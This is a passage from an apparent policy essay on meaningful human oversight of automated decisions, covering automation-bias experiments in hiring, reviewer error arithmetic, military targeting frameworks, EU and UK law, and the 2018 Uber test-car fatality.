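An employer might hope that a recruiter would at least notice discrimination. In 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated an AI that gave no advice, balanced advice, or advice with a moderate or severe racial bias. These are the results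 for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | Share of the advice that favoured White candidates | Probability that participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

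When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its advice almost exactly. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still partly influenced by them. When the AI recommended no White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice.

The candidates' equal qualifications probably made the advice more influential than it would be in many real decisions, since participants had little other basis for choosing and could follow it without picking a worse candidate. Equal qualifications also make this kind of bias hard for a reviewer to detect, because each choice looks defensible on its own and the discrimination appears only when someone counts the choices across many files. Each participant saw a severely biased set of recommendations only once.

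*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that found a different kind of failure. In it, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

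Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. But the participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women.

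Wilson and colleagues' participants relied heavily on the AI and Gaudeul and colleagues' participants relied on it little, yet neither group filtered out the discriminatory advice. Making reviewers more sceptical would therefore not be enough, because someone who distrusts all advice rejects the good with the bad. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants in the 2023 experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system.

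### What 29 seconds per case can achieve

Suppose a reviewer must check 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has about 29 seconds for each. The software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. She catches half of its errors, but she also overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs.

| The software's output | Cases | What the reviewer does | Errors at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
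| Wrong | 20 | Corrects 10 | 10 |
| Correct | 980 | Overturns 49 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | Changes 59 | 59 |

She fixes 10 errors but creates 49, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 59. The employer could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every case, even though the review left the applicants worse off.

These percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning applies generally. Let p be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs that she overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

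p × c > (1 − p) × f.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.5, f must be below about 1 per cent, so she can wrongly overturn no more than about one correct output in a hundred.

The count gives all errors equal weight, though some may be more serious than others. Her review would still be worthwhile if each error she fixed did more than 4.9 times as much harm as each one she created. This could easily be true of a scan, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second test. It is less likely in hiring if she wrongly rejects people the software had rightly passed.

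Better software makes the reviewer's task harder. In the example, she corrects one error every 48 minutes. If the developers reduce the error rate to 0.2 per cent and she still catches half the errors, she will correct one a day, and f must stay below 0.1 per cent. She then has to read 1,000 files attentively to make one correction, and attention fades in this kind of work.

A reviewer who notices a mistake may still let it pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If approval takes one click and a reversal takes a written report, a reviewer with 29 seconds has a strong reason to approve. Under extreme time pressure, she loses causal power as well as knowledge, like a driver who needs more time to take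 over than the warning gives her.

### Reviewers who are weaker than the system

Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to correct it, an irony that Sterz and colleagues note. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources, which means that the physicians with access to it did not know how to take full advantage of it.

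If a reviewer replaces the software's yes-or-no answer with her own whenever the two differ, the final answer is always hers, and the error rate is the same as if she had worked alone. Suppose the software is right in 98 per cent of cases and she is right in 90 per cent. Her review will then raise the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 20 to 100. To improve on the software's accuracy, she must know which cases she is more likely to get right than the software is.

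In Anthropic's experiment, human approval added very little protection beyond auto mode. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Better software can also make its human reviewers less effective, even before they lose any skill. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters who were "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. An employer who upgrades the software without changing the review procedure may therefore make the reviewers less effective.

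### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewer misses an error, she is often the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

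Gaube and colleagues describe how poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm and creates an illusion of human control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in European Union institutions, likewise warns organisations against adding a person to an automated decision to deflect accountability for it.

In the example of the 1,000 decisions, the reviewer's name is on all 59 errors. She caused 49 of them herself, in cases where the software had been right. But her employer gave her 29 seconds for each case, and nobody can judge an application properly in that time. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is not responsible for a mistake if she lacked the knowledge to avoid it and had no way to obtain that knowledge. Her employer could have known the pace was too fast, and could have changed it.

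Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. A reviewer who has ten minutes for each file and approves them all unread is to blame for what she misses. To judge whether an operator is to blame, we can ask how other competent and careful people would have done in the same position. About 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so there would be little point in blaming any one of them. If 95 per cent had refused it, blaming a tester who approved it would be more reasonable.

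Blaming the wrong person also leaves the cause of the failure uncorrected. An employer who dismisses the reviewer and hires another to work at the same pace should still expect about 59 errors the next day.

### When operators improve decisions

The experiments may underestimate operators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. At work, people often know the case, can ask a colleague or call the person concerned, and care about the result.

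Operators do catch errors in such settings. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when the software had calculated it wrongly, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, an interviewee recalls a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it described "something completely different". If she had not read it, the person she was helping might have received the wrong care plan.

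The hotline staff and the social worker had something to compare the output with, but a programmer who sees one command out of hundreds may not. This may also explain why Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. They know what they want built, and a plan describes it in terms they can judge. Users often reject plans because they prefer a different approach, though, so the 39 per cent figure does not show how often they catch something dangerous.

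Designers can give reviewers a similar advantage. In a later trial, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The physicians could not have produced the signal themselves in the time they had.

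In selective referral, the reviewer sees only the cases in which the software is uncertain. One method, conformal prediction, has the software propose a set of answers instead of one. Its developers choose how often the set must contain the correct answer, for example at least 95 per cent of the time. The software decides if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks, decisions are more accurate when people choose only from the proposed set.

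The next table applies selective referral to the earlier example. The software refers 100 of the 1,000 cases, so the reviewer has nearly five minutes for each. Suppose the extra time lets her catch 80 per cent of the errors she sees, but she still overturns 5 per cent of correct outputs.

| | She reviews all 1,000 cases | She reviews 100 cases, which contain 15 of the 20 errors | She reviews 100 cases, which contain 2 of the 20 errors |
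|---|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 10 | 12 | About 2 |
| Errors she creates | 49 | About 4 | About 5 |
| Errors at the end | 59 | About 12 | About 23 |

When the referred cases contain most of the errors, the software and the reviewer together make about 12 mistakes. The software alone makes 20, and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would make 100 alone. But if the software's uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the referred cases will contain only about 2 errors, and her review again adds more errors than it removes.

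Joint decisions are therefore better than either party's alone only under certain conditions:

- The software is uncertain mainly where it is likely to be wrong. Software that learned to prefer confident voices may be quite certain when it rejects someone who stammers.
- The reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases it refers, usually because she knows or can find out something that it cannot.
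- She can form her own view. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing her the software's answer only after she has reached one, since people who see a risk score first tend to notice the facts that support it.
- The number of referred cases is small enough for her to study each one.
- Somebody checks a sample of the cases that the software decides alone. In the favourable version of the example, five errors remain among them, and the reviewer never sees those files.

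A statistical guarantee does not replace such checks. Like the probabilistic guarantees under Property 1, the 95 per cent in conformal prediction is an average that may not hold for a small group or for a new mix of applicants. The reviewer cannot tell from the files she receives whether it holds. The developers have to measure that, and her employer has to decide how many cases to refer and who will examine the rest.

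## What designers and organisations must supply

Even people who seem to have far more control than a recruiter, such as a pilot who releases a bomb, depend largely on decisions that others made before they started work.

### An air strike in bad weather

In 2019 Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, used a conventional air strike to show how little the person at the controls may decide. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, retells the case. The target is a military compound. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of it, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommended choice of weapons, the desired points of impact and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The mission then has six steps:

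1. Find: the pilot flies to the area from which the weapon can reach the target, using coordinates already in the navigation system.
2. Fix: on-board systems confirm the target, and the pilot usually does not check it by eye.
3. Track: the pilot has little to do, because a building does not move.
4. Target: legal and military experts have already approved the strike, so the pilot only enters data. The weather rules out a new estimate of harm to civilians.
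5. Engage: a computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot authorises it, and the bomb guides itself by GPS.
6. Assess: the pilot may be unable to see the result, and troops on the ground may have to check it.

The pilot performs the last human act before the explosion, but Umbrello thinks the pilot lacks full "cognitive clarity and awareness" of the situation. Ekelhof infers that we should look for control in the military as an organisation, which spreads control over many people and decisions.

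The case shows where people make decisions, but not that those decisions amount to meaningful human control. Suppose a family takes shelter in the compound an hour after the planners finish their estimate. The planners are no longer watching, the pilot cannot see through the cloud, and the bomb does not respond to the family's presence. Everyone has done their job, yet the strike fails the tracking condition. An organisation that spreads control across several people therefore needs someone to watch for changes after planning ends, and someone who can still call off the strike.

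Umbrello combines Ekelhof's account with the tracking and tracing conditions. He distinguishes an operational level, where planners choose targets, weapons and limits, from a design level, where engineers determine what a weapon responds to. Planners need to understand a weapon to judge whether it suits a mission, and engineers need to know how the military will use it to decide which reasons it must track. Umbrello concludes that if control is adequate at both levels, even a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can be under meaningful human control. He concedes that such control is harder to achieve for weapons on the ground, where the situation may keep changing.

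He also suggests that replacing the pilot in such a strike appears harmless, since the pilot decides so little. That follows only if present practice is good enough. The pilot's small role could instead be a reason to give the pilot better information.

### Layers, phases and feedback

Calvert summarises a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" of autonomous weapons that Verdiesen and colleagues proposed in 2021. It has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer in which people use the technology, and a governance layer in which institutions oversee that use. Each layer has tasks before, during and after deployment, which gives a grid of nine blocks. The table adapts this grid to the hiring system.

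| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers test the scores on people with different accents | The software refuses jobs outside its domain | Developers analyse wrongful rejections |
| Socio-technical | Recruiters practise on files with known errors | Recruiters review doubtful cases | Recruiters learn how their decisions turned out |
| Governance | The employer decides whether to buy the system | A panel watches the pass rates | An outside body investigates complaints |

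The recruiter at her screen appears only in the middle block. If the block to its right is empty, she never learns which of her decisions were wrong.

Calvert's own framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the technology, following the proximity scale. The user and the machine are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. Calvert derived the framework from nine principles, which he drew from the literature on weapons, cars and healthcare and on five related concepts. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others ask designers to:

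- distinguish influences close to the machine from distant ones;
- consider the whole system, including how its parts interact;
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- keep improving the system and its users;
- involve everyone with a stake in it;
- make clear how person and machine divide the work;
- build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not cause disaster.

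Ekelhof, Verdiesen, Umbrello and Calvert all reject the idea that control depends on one operator. Ekelhof describes how an organisation already works, while the others say how one should work. Verdiesen's grid makes it easy to spot a missing task, especially after deployment. Umbrello explains why planners and engineers need each other's knowledge. Calvert includes society at large and shows how experience with a system can lead regulators and designers to change it.

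Verdiesen and colleagues saw meaningful human control as mainly a relationship between an operator and a weapon, and proposed oversight as a broader concept. Calvert replied that later versions of meaningful human control already include institutions. They disagree largely about terminology, since both want the same institutions to act.

Learning from experience can weaken control as well as improve it. Calvert calls such learning, by the user or the machine, an implicit update, and he expects it to improve control, as he does explicit updates such as new software or a training course. But Matthias's robot dog learned from experience, and that was how its owners lost control of it. Anthropic's testers may also have learned the wrong lesson when they became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. An organisation should count learning as an improvement only after testing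 what the machine or the person has learned.

### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the word "control" for military systems. It takes mission command as its model, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under meaningful human command, a machine would act on its own within the limits of the commander's intent.

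They give two practical reasons. An enemy can jam the radio link that direct control depends on, and waiting for a person's approval gives up the speed that makes automation valuable. They also think it is contradictory to build an autonomous system and then supervise its every action.

These reasons count against direct supervision, which is how Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control. The reasons count much less against the four properties, which let a system act alone within a moral operational design domain. A commander's intent is similar to such a domain but covers only a single mission.

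The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it looks. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which a table in the chapter lists as a principle machines cannot meet. The table's entry for understanding, intent, orders and initiative is "Yes and No". A human lieutenant can notice that an order no longer serves its purpose and can answer for what she does instead. If a machine replaces her, someone else must take on her share of responsibility. That is probably the commander, who then needs to know how the machine will interpret the order. The tracking and tracing conditions still apply, even though "command" may describe the commander's job better than "control".

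According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also changed its terminology, and now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Seven decisions made away from the controls

In a civilian organisation, the equivalent of the pilot's briefing is a set of ordinary management decisions. The table lists seven for the hiring system.

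| Decision | Property it mainly supports | Who can make or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults and interfaces | 2 and 3 | Developers, and the employer where the software has settings |
| Staffing and quotas | 3 | Finance director and head of recruitment |
| Penalties for overriding | 3 | Line managers |
| Training | 2 and 3 | The employer, with information from the developers |
| Procurement terms | 3 and 4 | The employer before it signs, and mostly the supplier afterwards |
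| Incident reporting | 1 and 4 | The employer, the supplier and regulators |
| Power to withdraw the system | 1 and 3 | Senior managers and regulators |

Defaults matter most when people are busy. Suppose a recruiter has three days to review a rejection but is too busy to get to it. If the software sends the rejection automatically after three days, it goes out without her review. Holding it until she has looked at it would only cause a delay.

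The number of reviewers an employer needs is

cases × time per case ÷ time each reviewer can spend.

Suppose the software refers 100 cases a day, each takes ten minutes to review, and a recruiter can review attentively for five hours a day. The employer needs 3.3 recruiters, so it must assign four. A finance director who pays for only one cuts the time per case to three minutes, perhaps without realising it.

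Penalties can make a reviewer follow software that she believes is wrong. Suppose her manager deducts 10 points from her appraisal whenever an applicant she rescued turns out badly, and adds 2 points when one does well. If p is the probability that the software wrongly rejected an applicant, overruling it pays only if

2 × p > 10 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 83 per cent. An employer that regards both mistakes as equally serious should want her to act at anything above 50 per cent. If it gives no credit for successful rescues, overruling never pays, however certain she is. Removing the penalty would not be enough if overruling still took her extra time. The employer also has to record wrongful rejections, so that following the software blindly has a cost as well.

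Training helps reviewers recognise the software's typical errors, but the Pakistani physicians who followed flawed advice had completed 20 hours of training. Training also goes out of date, because new faults may replace the old ones when developers retrain the software. Recruiters therefore need to practise on errors from the current version.

The terms of a purchase contract can determine whether the employer can investigate a complaint. The employer should ask for access to the logs, notice before the developers retrain the software, permission to test it independently and the right to suspend it without paying a penalty. The employer has the most bargaining power before it signs. A small employer may have little even then, which is a good reason for regulators to set minimum terms.

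Incident reports reveal patterns that no single reviewer can see. If three recruiters each notice that a stammer lowered one applicant's score, each may treat the case as an oddity. A person who receives all three reports can ask the developers to investigate and can add the problem to the moral operational design domain. The reports have to go to someone with the authority to act on them, and managers must not punish the people who write them.

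The power to withdraw a system depends on having something to replace it. If 1,000 people apply and a first interview takes 15 minutes, interviewing them without the software takes 250 hours of work. A manager with nobody to do that work can switch the software off only by stopping recruitment. An organisation therefore has to keep some staff who can do the task without the software, which is an application of Calvert's principle of redundancy.

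### What overseers want from the job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied oversight as a job that people have to do all day. They held four workshops in Germany, each with three people aged 20 to 32 who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Each group met for two two-hour sessions.

In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed how they had approached the task and what they needed. In the second session, they designed an interface on paper. Three researchers coded the recordings and grouped the results into themes.

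Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this impossible and said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some then focused on unusual answers or on students who were about to fail. A participant who set out to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the others. Another, who looked for answers that had been given too many points, felt bad about lowering students' marks.

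Faas and colleagues identified four needs: a clear role, an understanding of the AI, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people and with the AI. They combined these with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with each other and makes tolerable demands. They used both to derive 12 considerations for designers, such as giving feedback on the effect of each intervention and preventing overload.

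The study explains how a badly designed job can weaken a conscientious person's intentions. The researchers did not test the proposed designs, so the study does not show that these designs help people catch errors. The work people enjoy may even conflict with what the task requires. Some participants preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most fun. Checking only students who are about to fail is kind, but it leaves other students' unearned marks in place.

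Some groups removed the button for accepting an individual grade because it tempted them to grade everything again. That makes sense if the overseer's job is to examine a sample, but an unopened answer then looks the same in the records as a checked one, which weakens the backward link. One proposal would let overseers correct grades only by asking the AI to evaluate the answer again. This clearly separates the two roles, but it removes the power to overrule the AI, which a recruiter who reviews rejections needs to keep.

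Faas and colleagues note that participants had little experience of automated grading and did the task only briefly. They also point out that an interface can make a workload easier to manage, but that supervisors still have to avoid assigning too much work.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 14 sets out how providers must design a system for oversight, and Article 26 sets out deployers' obligations.

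| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and use | Build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively | Follow the instructions for use |
| Knowledge | Enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias | Assign people with the necessary competence and training |
| Power | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | Give them the necessary authority and support |
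| Problems during use | Identify suitable oversight measures before sale | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents |

Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

This division follows Property 3 fairly closely. A provider breaches its duty if it leaves out the means to override a score, and an employer breaches a separate duty if it forbids recruiters to use those means. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and does not explicitly address quotas or penalties for overriding. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Whether 29 seconds per file counts as "necessary support" is therefore open to interpretation, initially by the employer.

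Neither article applies to the hiring system yet. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring. The deadline is August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act*, also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI have applied since 2 August 2026. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle legislation.

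The postponement left the content of the oversight duties unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only bought itself time. For now, an employer in the EU has to look mainly to data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It gives the employer a reason to involve a person in the decision, but specifies little about the conditions in which that person must work.

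### The United Kingdom and the "mere presence" of a person

British data protection law, as amended in 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. People subject to significant decisions of this kind can make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

In September 2026 a committee of both Houses of Parliament considered what human involvement requires. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in time.

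In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

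These recommendations do not change the law. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but it had not appeared when campaigners and experts wrote to the Prime Minister, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Also in November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) examined gaps in the regulation of advanced AI, including mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop.

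### Whether spreading control thins responsibility

If developers, buyers, managers and regulators all share control, each may leave it to the others to prevent a harm. One participant in the grading workshops felt safer because responsibility for the result was shared. Hepworth and colleagues answer a related worry by saying that a chain of responsibility always exists, since people always decide to deploy a system. But the weapon whose programmers and commanders each relied on the other had a chain of decisions behind it and still failed the tracing condition.

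A better reply is that the effect depends on how the organisation spreads control. Suppose the software rejects a qualified applicant because she stammers. The lead developer could have removed tone of voice from the scoring. The procurement manager could have refused to buy software that nobody had tested on people who stammer. The head of recruitment could have sent such cases to a recruiter. Any one of these decisions would have prevented the rejection, so N is 0 for each person under the 1 / (N + 1) rule that Douer and Meyer describe, and each has a responsibility of 1.

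Suppose only a unanimous vote of a three-member committee can stop the software. If all three vote to keep it running, one member's vote would be decisive only if the other two changed theirs, so N is 2 and each member's responsibility is 1/3. People each have full responsibility for a harm when any one of them can prevent it alone, but less when they can prevent it only by acting together.

An organisation could therefore let any one of several people pause a system but require a joint decision to restart it. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, which are tolerable in hiring but could be dangerous in a moving car. The organisation must also tell each person that they have this power. Otherwise the responsibility exists only in the calculation, and the forward link is missing.

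### Whether institutional oversight can be ceremonial

In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. According to Crick's summary, Green argues that these policies often expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and can give false reassurance about flawed systems. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, institutions should instead have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Johann Laux also focuses on institutions rather than reviewers, and recommends "institutionalised distrust", which means designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail.

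One objection is that institutions fail too. A panel can meet every month and approve reports without reading them, much as a hurried reviewer approves a score without checking it. Its members may depend on the managers they are supposed to check, and a second panel set up to supervise them would have the same problem.

This objection is sound if an institution proves its oversight with documents alone, but weaker if the institution must pass tests that it could fail. For example, an outside examiner could mix 40 wrongly rejected applications into the recruiters' normal work. If the recruiters correct only 10, the catch rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38 per cent. The employer could then no longer cite its written policy to claim that its recruiters find most errors. The examiner should then check whether the employer changed anything as a result,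 such as the quota or the software.

Rejected applicants can provide another test, because they have no interest in protecting the institution. Crick points out that their agency matters as well as the operator's, and that they need notice, reasons and an effective way to challenge the decision. Successful challenges show that the employer can correct itself. If hundreds of applicants challenge their rejections and none succeeds, the software may be very accurate, but an outsider should re-examine a sample of the files to check.

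## Cases in which human control was nominal

The people in the following cases each had the formal power to stop a car, a dismissal, a denial of payment or an air strike, but they were in a similar position to a panel that approves reports without reading them. They differed in how much they could actually have done. The operator of a test car in Arizona had a few seconds to intervene but was not watching the road, while doctors at an American insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each decision.

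### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the automated driving system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

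| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
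| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
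| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

The software predicted an object's path from a record of its past positions, but it discarded that record whenever it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software treated her as a new object after each reclassification. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

The braking design relied on the operator as the last safeguard. In an emergency that called for unusually hard or sudden braking, the system did nothing for one second. The delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but she received no signal that it had begun. After that second, the system braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact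 less severe.

We can estimate from the speeds in the NTSB's report what immediate braking would have achieved. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber limited the increase in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second, so braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to roughly 35 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber raised this limit to 20, at which immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour.

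The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

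Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. The videos they checked between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones. Uber had evidence that operators were not always watching the road, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

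Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the personal phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Drivers need 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so some attentive drivers would not have stopped in time. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, which should have made them faster than average.

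About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a signal even though she was often looking down. If an alarm had sounded when the system first detected Herzberg, an equally fast response with full braking would just have stopped the car in time. But the system could not have given a useful alarm then, because it did not yet predict a collision.

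Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune* that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

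The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

Vasquez deserves some of the blame because she could have watched the road and knew it was her job. But her position was also partly a moral crumple zone. Her conviction did not address the decisions about braking and staffing, which would have endangered pedestrians whenever any operator looked away.

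All four properties were at least partly missing. Uber strictly enforced the geographical limits of the system's operational design domain by preventing it from starting outside a mapped route. But Uber let the system drive at night among people whose behaviour the software did not anticipate, even though it trained operators to expect such people (Property 1). The operator received no sign that the software kept changing its classification (Property 2). She had full authority to brake, but her ability to do so depended on her attention, which the job wore down and nobody checked (Property 3).

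Property 4 was partly present. Vasquez knew her duty, but Uber's testing division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so the forward link was weak for the people above her. The backward link was unusually strong, because investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second and connect it to particular design and staffing decisions.

### Drivers dismissed by software

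Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud among its drivers, and it can bar drivers from the platform by closing their accounts. A group of London drivers took Uber and a rival, Ola, to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to get an explanation of how the companies' algorithms worked. Under European data protection law, their right to an explanation depended largely on whether a person had been meaningfully involved in the decisions.

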